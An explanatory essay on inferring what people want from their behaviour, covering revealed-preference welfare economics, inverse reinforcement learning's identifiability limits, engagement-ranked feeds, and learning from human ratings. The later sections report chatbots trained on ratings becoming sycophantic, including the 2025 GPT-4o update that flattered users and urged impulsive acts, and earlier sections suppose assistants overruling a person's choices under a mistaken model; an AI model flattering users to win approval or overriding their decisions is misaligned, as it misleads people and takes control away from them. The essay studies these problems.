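In "Beyond Revealed Preference" (2009), Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel tried to judge people's welfare from their choices without assuming that the choices fit together. They record each choice along with its circumstances, such as the day or how the options were described. An option $x$ is then better for a person than $y$ if the person never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available. In symbols,

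$$x \,P^*\, y \quad \text{if and only if} \quad y \notin C(X,d) \text{ for every } (X,d) \text{ with } x, y \in X,$$

where $X$ is a menu, $d$ stands for the circumstances, and $C(X,d)$ contains whatever the person would choose from that menu in those circumstances.

This ranking cannot be circular. If the ticket were better than the meal, the meal better than the book, and the book better than the ticket, someone offered all three could never choose any of them. The criterion can also help when a person's choices conflict. If the smoker always takes the cheaper of two identical packets, whether he is calm or craving, the observer can say the cheaper one is better for him.

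But the criterion doesn't settle whether he should smoke. On Sunday he chooses to abstain when he could plan to smoke, and on Monday he smokes when he could abstain, so the criterion ranks neither option above the other. Watching him for longer won't help, because further choices can remove comparisons from the ranking but cannot add any. For example, if a woman once put salt in her coffee because someone had switched the jars, the observer could no longer conclude that sugar in her coffee is better for her than salt.

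Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow the observer to exclude choices that people make by mistake. The salt is an easy case, but the smoker is a harder one. If the observer excludes Monday's purchase because he had a craving, she concludes that abstaining is better for him. If she excludes Sunday's payment because he had forgotten how much he enjoys smoking, she concludes that smoking is better. If she excludes both, she has no evidence left about which is better for him.

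Somebody has to decide which choices to exclude, and the smoker may not give a consistent answer. On Sunday he may say that Monday's choice was a mistake, and on Monday he may say the opposite. Bernheim and Rangel would rely on evidence from psychology and neuroscience about how a person made a choice, such as whether he noticed all the options or remembered the relevant facts. This is better than letting officials exclude any choice they think foolish, but the evidence cannot establish how large an error must be to disqualify a choice. On Monday, smokers may overestimate how much they will enjoy a cigarette, and on Sunday they may underestimate how strong the craving will be. A scientist who measured both errors would still have to decide which of them disqualifies a choice.

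Bernheim later proposed a stricter standard, which reduces this discretion by excluding a choice only if the person misunderstood the options or their consequences. If the care worker misread the price of her loan, for example, the observer can exclude her choice without deciding how much she ought to care about money. If the smoker understands what smoking will do to him but cares more about Monday's pleasure when Monday comes, neither of his choices can be excluded, so the standard still gives no ranking, and perhaps it shouldn't give one.

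### Whether there is a rational agent underneath

Excluding mistakes helps an observer discover someone's true preferences only if the person has such preferences. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden questioned whether people do in "Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent" (2016). They argue that behavioural economists often treat a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell that causes errors. If this were accurate, economists could correct for the errors and recover the consistent preferences underneath. But psychologists have not found such an agent, and a person can reason correctly and still have inconsistent preferences.

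SuperReasoner is an imaginary person who has the ordinary range of human feelings but makes no errors of reasoning, attention or memory. In a cafeteria, he may feel like having cake when the cake is at the front of the display and fruit when the fruit is. He knows that the order affects what he feels like eating but not how anything tastes. If he follows his desire each time, it is hard to say what mistake he has made. Similarly, a smoker who knew every fact about tobacco could still want to abstain on Sunday and want to smoke on Monday. Correcting all his errors might leave the conflict unchanged.

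The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied the same year in "On the Econ Within" that economists can try to correct people's mistakes without believing in an inner agent. In a related defence in 2021, Bernheim accepted that people may form their judgements only when they have to choose, and that these judgements may vary with the circumstances. An economist can still exclude a choice if the person misunderstood the options, and can leave the other conflicts unresolved. This seems to be the best reply, because it does not require anyone to have complete and consistent preferences. For example, the care worker could be wrong about her loan even if she has no settled view about most things.

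The reply works by giving up the claim that the smoker's two choices must be imperfect signs of one underlying preference. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden are right that removing a person's errors need not produce a single ranking, but some people may still have stable preferences beneath their mistakes. If the smoker stops buying cigarettes once he learns what they do to his lungs, ignorance was the problem. If he learns everything and still pays his neighbour every Sunday and the tobacconist every Monday, more information is unlikely to resolve the conflict.

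In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), Sugden proposes that economists ask whether people have the opportunity to get what they want at each moment, rather than try to satisfy their corrected preferences. He doubts that many people want others to restrain them. The gym experiment gives him some support, since many of the gym's members would apparently sign almost any contract. But the members were also willing to pay for a reward that would make them exercise more, so some of them did want help changing their behavior. Such a reward gives a person another reason to go to the gym without taking away the opportunity to stay at home.

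## Why behaviour alone does not determine a person's values

An economist can simply report that the smoker's choices on Sunday and Monday conflict, but an assistant that orders his shopping has to either buy cigarettes or leave them out. Even a record of everything he buys for years might not show which he wants, because two people who want different things can behave identically in every situation, and no record of their behaviour could then distinguish them.

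### From actions to a reward function

Inverse reinforcement learning begins with a description of the person's circumstances. The engineer lists the states he can be in, such as Monday morning with cigarettes in the house, the actions he can take in each state, and how likely each action is to lead to each later state. She also needs a rule that predicts how someone with a given reward function would act. She then works backwards from his behaviour:

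1. She proposes a reward function.
2. For each action $a$ she calculates $Q(a)$, the total reward he can expect if he takes that action now and chooses as well as possible afterwards.
3. She uses the rule to turn these totals into a prediction of what he will do.
4. She compares the prediction with what he did, and adjusts the reward function until the two match as closely as possible.

If the rule were that people always take the best action, a single slip could rule out the true reward function. Engineers therefore often use a noisier rule, in which people take better actions more often:

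$$P(a) \propto e^{k\,Q(a)}.$$

The number $k$, which is unrelated to the $k$ in Ainslie's formula, measures how reliably the person chooses. At zero he chooses at random, and as $k$ grows he takes the best action more and more often. With only two actions, the formula becomes

$$\ln \frac{P(\text{buy})}{P(\text{not buy})} = k\,[\,Q(\text{buy}) - Q(\text{not buy})\,].$$

Suppose the smoker buys a packet on nine Mondays out of ten. The odds are nine to one, and the natural logarithm of nine is about 2.2. If $k$ is 1, buying is worth 2.2 units more to him than not buying, and if $k$ is 0.5, it is worth 4.4 units more. The engineer cannot learn $k$ from this record, but here $k$ affects only the units, not which option the smoker prefers.

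Hong Jun Jeon, Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan extended the rule in 2020 to many other kinds of feedback, including comparisons, corrections and switching a robot off. When a woman pushes a robot's arm aside, for example, they treat the push as a noisy choice from all the pushes she could have given. Any fault in the rule therefore affects inferences from these kinds of feedback as well as the study of shopping.

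### Errors that do not cancel out

Under the noisy rule, how often a person makes a mistake depends only on how much worse off it leaves him. Equally harmful mistakes in opposite directions are equally common, so they cancel out over a long record. But the defects that make choices less voluntary usually push people in one direction. For example, threats make people comply, and present bias makes the smoker buy cigarettes on Monday.

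Suppose that over ten weeks the smoker pays his neighbour on nine Sundays and buys a packet on nine Mondays. An engineer who treats all twenty choices as noisy evidence of one preference about smoking on Mondays will count ten for smoking and ten against, and conclude that he is indifferent. Ten years of the same behaviour would only make her more confident. Her model would predict a 50% chance of either choice on both days, although his choice on each day is easy to predict.

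*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. If an engineer treats the student's mistakes as random noise, the engineer cannot tell whether she underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. The engineer could assume a specific bias instead, but assuming the wrong bias may be worse than assuming none. If the engineer assumed that the student overvalues immediate rewards, the engineer might conclude that she enjoys writing through the night. An assistant built on that conclusion might delete her draft so that she could write it again.

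### Splitting behaviour into wants and errors

An engineer who does not know which biases a person has must use the same record of behaviour to infer both what the person wants and how the person's choices fall short of it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour cannot determine both.

Let $\pi$ be everything a person would do in every possible situation, and let $R$ be a reward function. An error model $p$ takes any reward function and returns the behaviour of a person with that reward function. The pair $(p, R)$ fits the person if $p(R) = \pi$. The theorem is that for every behaviour $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, there is an error model $p$ such that $(p, R)$ fits the person.

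The proof takes one line, because $p$ can be the error model on which the person does $\pi$ regardless of what he wants. The smoker's behaviour is therefore consistent even with the absurd claim that he only wants to grow leeks and is so bad at pursuing this that he buys cigarettes instead.

Three of the splits that always fit are especially simple:

| Split | What the smoker wants | How he chooses | What an assistant should do |
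|---|---|---|---|
| Full rationality | To do exactly what he does in each situation | He always takes the action with the highest score | Help him do it |
| The exact reverse | To avoid doing what he does | He always takes the action with the lowest score | Stop him |
| No preferences | Nothing, since every action scores zero | He follows a fixed pattern whatever the scores are | Anything at all |

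Watching him for longer does not help, because the theorem already assumes that the engineer knows $\pi$ completely. She can predict what he would do in any shop on any day, so she would learn nothing new from another year of receipts. Answering a question is also an action, so asking him what he wants helps only if she assumes that he is honest and knows his own mind.

Explaining someone's behaviour by the opposite of their apparent values is silly for a whole life, but it can be quite natural for a single decision. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, and the only hand that could beat hers is one with the two remaining tens. Bob is betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win the money and think he is unlikely to have both tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win a large pot, and take his confidence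 as a sign that he does have them. Calling is sensible under either reward function, even though the two are exact opposites.

Behaviour alone does not let an engineer rule out any reward function, so to be cautious she would need an action that is reasonably good under all of them. An earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues implies that whatever her system does, under some reward function it will fall short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

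### Why the simplest split is not the true one

Infinitely many curves pass through any set of points on a graph, and scientists normally deal with this by preferring the simplest. An engineer could likewise prefer the split that a computer can produce with the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this does not pick out the true one either:

1. A short program can work out a person's behaviour from any split that fits it, so no split can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
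2. The three splits in the table add only a line or two to a description of the behaviour. For full rationality, it is enough to give whatever he does a score of one and everything else a score of zero.
3. So these three splits are about as simple as any split can be.
4. A realistic split must also specify how strong each of his biases is and when it operates, and the behaviour does not determine this.
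5. So the realistic split is more complex than the three absurd ones, and a preference for simplicity counts against it.

They prove the third step for any programming language in which basic operations are short. Someone could invent a language in which the true split had a one-character name, but they would have to know the true split first. The fourth step is only a conjecture. Their evidence for it includes anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay. In one experiment, the number was the last digits of people's social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic error model would have to include differences like this for every bias.

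A related result does not depend on the conjecture. If a split fits, the engineer can reverse both the reward function and the error model, and the reversed pair will fit too. Reversing them takes very little extra code, so even if she found the true split, she would also have one that was about as simple but had the opposite reward function.

Other measures of simplicity do no better. Penalising slow programs leaves the absurd splits scoring about as well as before. Requiring the reward function and the error model to be similarly complex would rule out all three splits, but would still allow mixtures of them, such as treating the smoker as fully rational on weekdays and as having no preferences at weekends.

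People routinely work out what their friends want. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that they can do this only because they share assumptions about what people tend to want and which mistakes they tend to make, and that nobody learns these assumptions from behaviour alone. This is consistent with the theorem, but people share the assumptions only partly. In one study they cite, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about which choice in an experiment was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Because people's judgements differ, an engineer who copies human judgement has to decide whose to copy.

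### Two readings of the smoker

Assuming that people are roughly rational is enough to rule out the absurd splits. It does not decide between reasonable ones. Suppose the engineer somehow knows that a cigarette on Monday gives the smoker 6 units of pleasure, and wants to know how much harm it does him on Tuesday. Here are two readings of the same man:

| | Reading A | Reading B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm on Tuesday | 10 | 5 |
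| His error | Present bias, with a $\beta$ of 0.5 | On Sunday he wrongly believes the harm will be 8 |
| Value of smoking to him on Sunday | 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 10 = −2 | 6 − 8 = −2 |
| Value of smoking to him on Monday | 6 − 0.5 × 10 = +1 | 6 − 5 = +1 |
| Value of smoking without the error | 6 − 10 = −4 | 6 − 5 = +1 |
| What an assistant should do | Remove the cigarettes | Leave them |

In both readings, he will pay up to 2 units on Sunday to have no cigarettes in the house, and he will smoke on Monday if he can. The noisy rule does not distinguish the two readings either, because it depends only on the differences in value, which are the same in both. If $k = 1$, he smokes on 73 per cent of Mondays in either reading.

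An extra test can exclude one version of reading B, but a revised version may still fit the result. Suppose that on Monday the engineer offers the man a cigarette to smoke on Wednesday, and he has to decide at once. In reading A, both the pleasure and the harm are in the future, so the cigarette is worth −2 to him and he declines. In reading B, he makes no mistake on Monday, so it is worth +1 and he accepts. If he declines, the engineer can revise reading B by supposing that the man overestimates the harm of any cigarette he cannot smoke yet, and not just on Sundays. Wednesday's cigarette is then worth −2 in the revised reading too, so both readings predict that he declines.

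The engineer could act on probabilities instead. Removing the cigarettes benefits him by 4 units if reading A is right and harms him by 1 if reading B is right, so she should remove them if she thinks the probability of A is above one in five. But if both readings predict everything he does equally well, watching him cannot change the probability she started with.

A mistake here matters more if the assistant can act without asking him. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a system designed to serve a person's supposed reward function can gain by taking decisions away from that person whenever their choices serve that function badly. An assistant built on reading A would have reason to overrule him every Monday, and it would be wrong each time if reading B were true.

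### When the engineer knows the bias

Even if a psychologist tells the engineer that reading A is right about his bias and that his $\beta$ is exactly 0.5, this may not be enough to determine his values. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, study what an observer can learn about people who do not discount the future at a constant rate. They assume that there are finitely many states and actions, that every sequence of choices ends after a limited number of steps, and that people choose by a version of the noisy rule. They also assume that the observer knows the person's complete behaviour and exactly how he discounts.

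Their example is a woman deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a value of −1 to her, exercising −16, and the benefits afterwards +30. She divides the value of anything one step away by two and of anything two steps away by three. Before joining, she values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = +1. Once she is at the gym, she values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1. If she sticks to her original plan, she joins and exercises. If she doesn't foresee her change of mind, she joins and then goes home. If she foresees it, she never joins. An observer inferring her values from her behaviour therefore has to know both how she discounts and how accurately she predicts her own choices.

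The main theorem covers all three kinds of people. Let $d(t)$ be the weight a person gives to a reward $t$ steps away. Then for every true reward function $R_1$ there is another, $R_2$, that would make the person behave exactly the same but would lead someone who discounts at a constant rate $\gamma$ to act differently. This holds in any setting where the person's actions affect which state comes next, unless $d(1)/d(0)$ equals $\gamma$. For the smoker, $d(1)/d(0)$ is 0.5, while an assistant that gives Tuesday the same weight as Monday uses a $\gamma$ of 1, so the theorem applies to it.

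Suppose that smoking on Monday gives the smoker 1.5 units of pleasure and does only 1 unit of harm later, and that getting rid of the cigarettes on Sunday is worth 2.25 to him because he enjoys pleasing his wife. He has the same bias as in reading A, which halves the value of later effects. On Monday, smoking is worth 1.5 − 0.5 × 1 = +1. On Sunday, keeping the cigarettes is worth 0.5 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.25, which is 2 less than getting rid of them. He therefore behaves exactly as in reading A. But without the bias, smoking on Monday would be worth +0.5 to him, compared with −4 in reading A.

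The theorem shows that such a reward function always exists, though it may not be plausible. If the engineer knew that the man lived alone, or could assume that he gets nothing out of paying his neighbour except a Monday without cigarettes, she could work out both the pleasure and the harm from his two choices. She would not need this knowledge or assumption for people who discount at a constant rate. If her rule describes them correctly, every reward function that fits their behaviour ranks the possible courses of action the same way.

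### When the error model is slightly wrong

Engineers never know a person's biases exactly. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) asked how much a small error in the assumed rule linking values to choices can distort the inferred reward function. They measured the distance between the true and inferred reward functions on a scale from 0 (identical rankings of all courses of action) to 1 (opposite rankings).

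Being wrong about $k$ does no harm, as the example of the nine Mondays suggests. But if the engineer is wrong about the discount rate, however slightly, she has no guarantee that the distance will be less than 0.5, which is considered very large. The same is true if she is slightly wrong about what the person's actions lead to, or if he is slightly wrong about it and she doesn't realise.

When large gains and losses nearly cancel, a small difference in how much someone weights the future can change whether the total is positive or negative. A gain of 1,000 now and a loss of 1,040 next year total +12 for someone who weights next year at 0.95 and about −9 for someone who weights it at 0.97. Economists' estimates of how people discount the future differ by much more than 0.02.

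Small errors in the record can also mislead an observer. A man who buys cigarettes on 51 days out of 100 and one who buys them on 49 have opposite preferences under the noisy rule, and a few missing receipts could make one look like the other. The theorem is less serious here than it sounds, because Skalse and Abate's scale does not account for the strength of a preference. It therefore treats confusing these two men as a huge error, although neither would lose much by it.

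All these results concern the worst case, and the typical error may be far smaller. Skalse and Abate suggest that an engineer might get better guarantees by considering only a limited set of reward functions, provided the true one is among them. They do not settle whether equally small errors are as harmful when people discount hyperbolically.

### Changing the choices people face

Some ambiguity disappears if the engineer can change a person's options. Amin and Singh (2016) explain in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that some differences between reward functions, such as the choice of units, never affect behaviour, while others have not affected it yet. If a mouse always runs to one corner of a maze, the experimenter can't tell whether it also values a spot on the way there. She can find out by moving the walls so that the corner is much farther away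 than the other spot.

If an experimenter can arrange any choices she likes, she can find an agent's whole reward function with a short procedure. She first has the agent choose between pairs of outcomes, halving the list of candidates each time until she finds the best and the worst. Then, for each remaining outcome, she offers the agent either that outcome for certain or a gamble between the best and the worst. She adjusts the odds until the agent would switch, and those odds show how good the outcome is. Because each experiment can test every outcome at once, she needs fewer than 30 experiments to measure 1,000 outcomes to within a hundredth of the scale from worst to best. Amin and Singh consider such freedom unrealistic, and also give a method for choosing experiments from a limited set.

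The method assumes that the agent acts optimally in every experiment, which is in doubt for the smoker. If the engineer ran the procedure on a Sunday, she would find that he prefers a Monday without cigarettes, but if she ran it on a Monday, she would find that he prefers to smoke. Each run would give her a complete and precise reward function, but the two functions would conflict.

### Building known biases in

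Another approach is to put specific biases into the rule and estimate them together with what the person wants. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. In its examples, simulated people walk through a small grid of streets to find somewhere to eat. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Beth reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop. An observer who assumes that people are consistent can explain Alice's detour only as noise. An observer who allows for temptation can infer that she prefers the café, but not strongly enough to resist the doughnuts when she passes them.

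In one test, a person chose doughnuts on two walks and the café on a third. A model that did not allow for time inconsistency inferred that the person preferred doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' model put the probability that the person preferred the café at 59 per cent, because one of the routes looked like an attempt to avoid temptation. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54 per cent also thought the person preferred the café, but the margin of error was seven points, so the true split could easily have been even.

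Either a false belief or temptation can explain the same walk. If a noodle bar near Beth's route is closed, she may have been avoiding doughnuts, or she may have been heading for noodles without knowing that the bar was shut. The 120 people who knew that the walkers had accurate information and had seen them choose the café before favoured explanations based on temptation. Another 71 people without this background more often suggested a false belief or a simple preference. People's initial assumptions about the walkers affected which explanation they gave, as they should when the behaviour fits several.

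This approach requires the engineer to list the right biases and to judge in advance how common and strong they are. If her list includes present bias but not exaggerated fears about health, she will choose reading A because she has excluded reading B.

A person's bias can help an observer infer their values if the observer knows about it. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person can reach two rewards only by going near a hole. A rational person stays away whatever the rewards are, so the observer learns nothing about which one they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and goes for the larger one, which shows the observer which one they prefer. But the observer has to know that the person is an optimist and doesn't simply enjoy danger.

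### Learning the biases from data

Shah and colleagues tried to avoid listing biases by training a neural network to learn how people's choices go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that this is impossible without assumptions, so they assumed that a person plans the same way in similar situations. They also assumed either that the engineer already knows what the person wants in some tasks or that the person is close to rational.

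They tested the idea on twelve kinds of simulated agents, some of them short-sighted, overconfident or tempted by nearby rewards, which moved around small maps with seven squares that gave or cost them points. After inferring each agent's reward function, they calculated how much of the possible reward a system would earn for the agent by acting on it:

| What the learner assumed | Average share of the possible reward |
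|---|---|
| The agent is perfectly rational | 67% |
| The agent follows the noisy rule | 80% |
| Errors learned from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Errors learned, starting from near-rationality | 86% |
| Errors learned with neither assumption | 3% |

Learning the errors worked better than assuming the wrong rule, but the neural network's imprecise planning removed much of the benefit. For a perfectly rational agent, a learner that calculated exactly earned 98 per cent, while the networks that learned the errors earned about 87 per cent.

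The version with neither assumption predicted behaviour best. For the rational agent, it correctly predicted 72 per cent of moves on new maps, compared with 64 per cent for the version that started from near-rationality. But acting on the rewards it inferred earned almost nothing. An engineer who judged these systems only by how well they predicted behaviour would have picked the version that was worst at inferring what the agents wanted.

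These were simulations, and both of the added assumptions are hard to apply to the smoker. Assuming that he is close to rational does not favour either reading, because there is no standard for judging whether a $\beta$ of 0.5 is a larger departure from rationality than overestimating the harm by 3 units. Tasks with known rewards are easier to find for some activities than for others. An engineer can safely assume that the smoker wants to win when he plays chess, and can study his mistakes. But Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks, so his mistakes at chess may reveal little about his mistakes with tobacco. To study his mistakes with tobacco, she would need some choices about cigarettes for which she already knew what he wanted.

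## What happens when systems learn from clicks, ratings and past choices

Companies that train systems on human behaviour seldom have examples of choices where they already know what the person wanted. They use what they can easily record: clicks, time spent, ratings, and past purchases and decisions. The main problem with clicks is that people make them quickly, with hardly any thought. The main problem with ratings is that people usually rate an answer before they can know whether it was right. People often think harder about decisions such as loans and purchases, but they may have made them under pressure, and a list of what someone bought doesn't show what else they could have chosen.

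### Clicks and time spent

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a social media feed to a bowl of crisps at a party. If a guest eats nearly all the crisps, the host might refill the bowl because the guest evidently likes them, or take it away because the guest hopes somebody will. The paper models a company that wants only to make its users happy but judges their happiness by how long they stay. Anything that goes wrong in the model therefore comes from misreading behaviour, not from greed.

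The user in the model has an impulsive system and a reflective one. Each post appeals to the impulsive system with probability $p$, and if it does, the user goes on to the next post without considering whether to stop. Otherwise the reflective system decides. While it is still interested, it gets an average value of $v$ from each post, and after each post there is a probability $q$ that it remains interested. Every post also costs the user $W$, the value of what he could be doing instead. Once the reflective system has had enough, it gets nothing from further posts, but it cannot leave until a post fails to appeal to the impulsive system. If the user opens the app, his expected benefit $S$ and the expected number of posts $T$ that he sees are

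$$S = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

In each formula, the first term covers the posts he wants to see and the second covers the posts he sees after he would rather have stopped. The reflective system foresees this and does not open the app if $S$ would be negative.

Suppose $v$ is 3, $W$ is 1 and $q$ is 0.8, so that he wants to see five posts on average and gains 2 from each. The company then changes the feed:

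| Feed | Posts seen | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with no impulsive appeal ($p = 0$) | 5 | 10 |
| Interest lasts longer ($q = 0.9$, $p = 0$) | 10 | 20 |
| More impulsive appeal ($q = 0.8$, $p = 5/6$) | 10 | 5 |
| Still more ($q = 0.8$, $p = 0.9$) | 14 | 1 |
| More again ($q = 0.8$, $p = 0.92$) | 0 | 0, because he stops opening the app |

An engineer who doubles the average session from five posts to ten may have doubled the user's benefit or halved it, and session length doesn't show which. If she keeps increasing the posts' impulsive appeal, sessions get longer until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when only this appeal changes, sessions are longest at the point where the user gets no benefit.

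Impulsive appeal can sometimes help the user. If more gripping posts were also better, so that $v$ was 3 + $p$, his benefit would rise from 10 to about 11.5 as $p$ increased, then begin to fall. Longer sessions can also be a misleading sign of benefit even when he isn't acting on impulse. A feed of less valuable posts that held his interest for longer, with a $v$ of 1.5 and a $q$ of 0.9, would show him ten posts and give him a benefit of only 5.

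The model counts only the reflective system's preferences as the user's own, which assumes an answer to a question that Schelling left open. But a man who laughs at forty videos and then says he wasted the evening did get something out of them. The model also assumes that the reflective system predicts the impulsive one correctly. If the user underestimated $p$, as people often underestimate their own present bias, he might keep opening an app that leaves him worse off every time.

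*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) examined Twitter's feed, which ranked tweets by predicting how people would react to them, for example whether they would reply or linger for two minutes. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets that this ranking would have shown each of them, along with the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. The participants saw both sets mixed in random order and answered questions about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

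The table gives the difference between the ranked tweets and the most recent ones, in standard deviations:

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger that the author expressed | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Anger that the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness that the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
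| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranking than without it. For political tweets, people's behaviour therefore conflicted with their stated wishes. This would happen if people replied to infuriating tweets they would rather not have seen. But for tweets as a whole, people slightly preferred the ones the ranking picked, and the ranking made them a little happier as well as angrier. The audit therefore doesn't show that ranking by engagement generally works against what users say they want.

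Ranking by what people say they want also has problems. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's tweets by that person's answers about what they wanted to see, the feed became less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other political side. Attacks on the reader's political opponents were about as common as before. People may want to read such attacks even when they think about it calmly, in which case impulse does not explain why the attacks appear in their feeds.

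The new ranking drew on only about twenty tweets, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement, so a larger pool might have given a better feed. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The audit measured feelings immediately after each tweet. In a longer experiment on Facebook and Instagram that Milli and colleagues cite, those platforms' ranking had no significant effect on people's hostility towards political opponents.

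### Ratings and flattery

Chatbot developers can ask people directly which answers they like. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they fit a scoring function to people's choices between answers, commonly using the same noisy choice rule as in inverse reinforcement learning. They then train the chatbot to give higher-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for straying too far from how it wrote before.

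This works well for much of what people use chatbots for, since anyone can see whether an email is polite or a summary is short enough. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of a model more than a hundred times its size that had not been. Models trained this way also gave truthful answers more often on one standard test.

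Ratings can mislead when raters cannot judge what matters. Suppose a man asks about his plan to open a café, and the plan has a hidden flaw. One answer points out the flaw and the other encourages him. Of 100 raters, 20 understand the flaw, and all of them prefer the answer that points it out. The other 80 think both answers are competent, and 56 of them pick the encouraging one because it is more pleasant. The encouraging answer wins by 56 to 44, so its fitted score is about 0.24 higher (the natural logarithm of 56/44). A chatbot trained to raise its score may then encourage nearly everyone.

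Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as pursuing human approval, sometimes by exploiting the quirks of the people who evaluate the answers. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that both human raters and scoring functions sometimes rated a well-written sycophantic answer above a correct one.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".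 The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* adds that ChatGPT's new memory feature made the effect stronger.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that a few testers told OpenAI the model seemed slightly "off", but the company released it because users in a trial had rated it favourably. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

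The episode shows that a chatbot's makers and many of its users can reject it even when it gets good ratings. It is weaker evidence about the effect of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone, because OpenAI blamed several changes that acted together. The people who complained may also not have been the ones who pressed thumbs-up.

Controlled experiments provide better evidence that the same person can like flattery and be misled by it. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants talked with a chatbot about a quarrel from their own lives. Those who received sycophantic answers became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Whether the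 answers served them badly depends on who was right in each quarrel, which is hard to know from one side's account.

Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) found much the same with politics in *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*. Across three experiments with 3,285 participants, people preferred chatbots that agreed with them to chatbots that challenged them. Short conversations with an agreeable chatbot left people with more extreme views and more certain of them. They also considered the agreeable chatbots unbiased, so they apparently did not notice that they were rewarding agreement.

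An earlier experiment had the opposite result. In María Victoria Carro's *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), people answered factual questions with help from either a standard chatbot or a sycophantic one, and could check what it told them. Those with the sycophantic chatbot trusted it less and used it less when they had the choice. People may recognize flattery when they can look up the answer, but reward it when they can't, as with a quarrel or a political opinion. If so, the ratings fail mainly because people don't know they are being flattered. But the experiments also differ in other ways, and none tested this explanation directly.

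### AI companions over a month

A single conversation may be too short for people to find out how they feel about a chatbot. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed people for four weeks to see whether how much they wanted to use a chatbot diverged from how much they liked it, as Berridge and Robinson believe happens in addiction.

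Researchers made five versions of one chatbot, from cold and formal to very warm. To do this, they found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship, for example by joking, claiming to have feelings or showing an interest in the user. They added or subtracted different amounts of it. About 2,000 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers randomly assigned each person a version and a topic, either personal matters or government policy. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions again a month later.

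In the first conversation, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 0-to-100 scale. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points, because people had tired slightly of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones more. They did not find the warm versions more helpful. Every week they also reported how sad they felt when their conversations ended, which Kirk and colleagues used as a measure of wanting. Sadness averaged 6 points higher with the warm versions and increased over the month, mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Those who had used a warm version also said they were more likely to seek AI companionship in future.

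After a month, people with warm versions had the same emotional health as people with cold ones, to within about 0.05 standard deviations, and there was no clear difference in loneliness or social contact. Conversations with the warm versions put people in a slightly better mood, but this benefit shrank with repetition.

Kirk and colleagues conclude that ratings from single conversations, which developers commonly use for training, exaggerate how much people will like a warm chatbot in the long run. Their figures support this, although people still found the warm versions more engaging after twenty conversations, as the first day's ratings had indicated. More importantly, a developer who looked only at the first day's ratings would have learned nothing about people's growing attachment or the lack of benefit.

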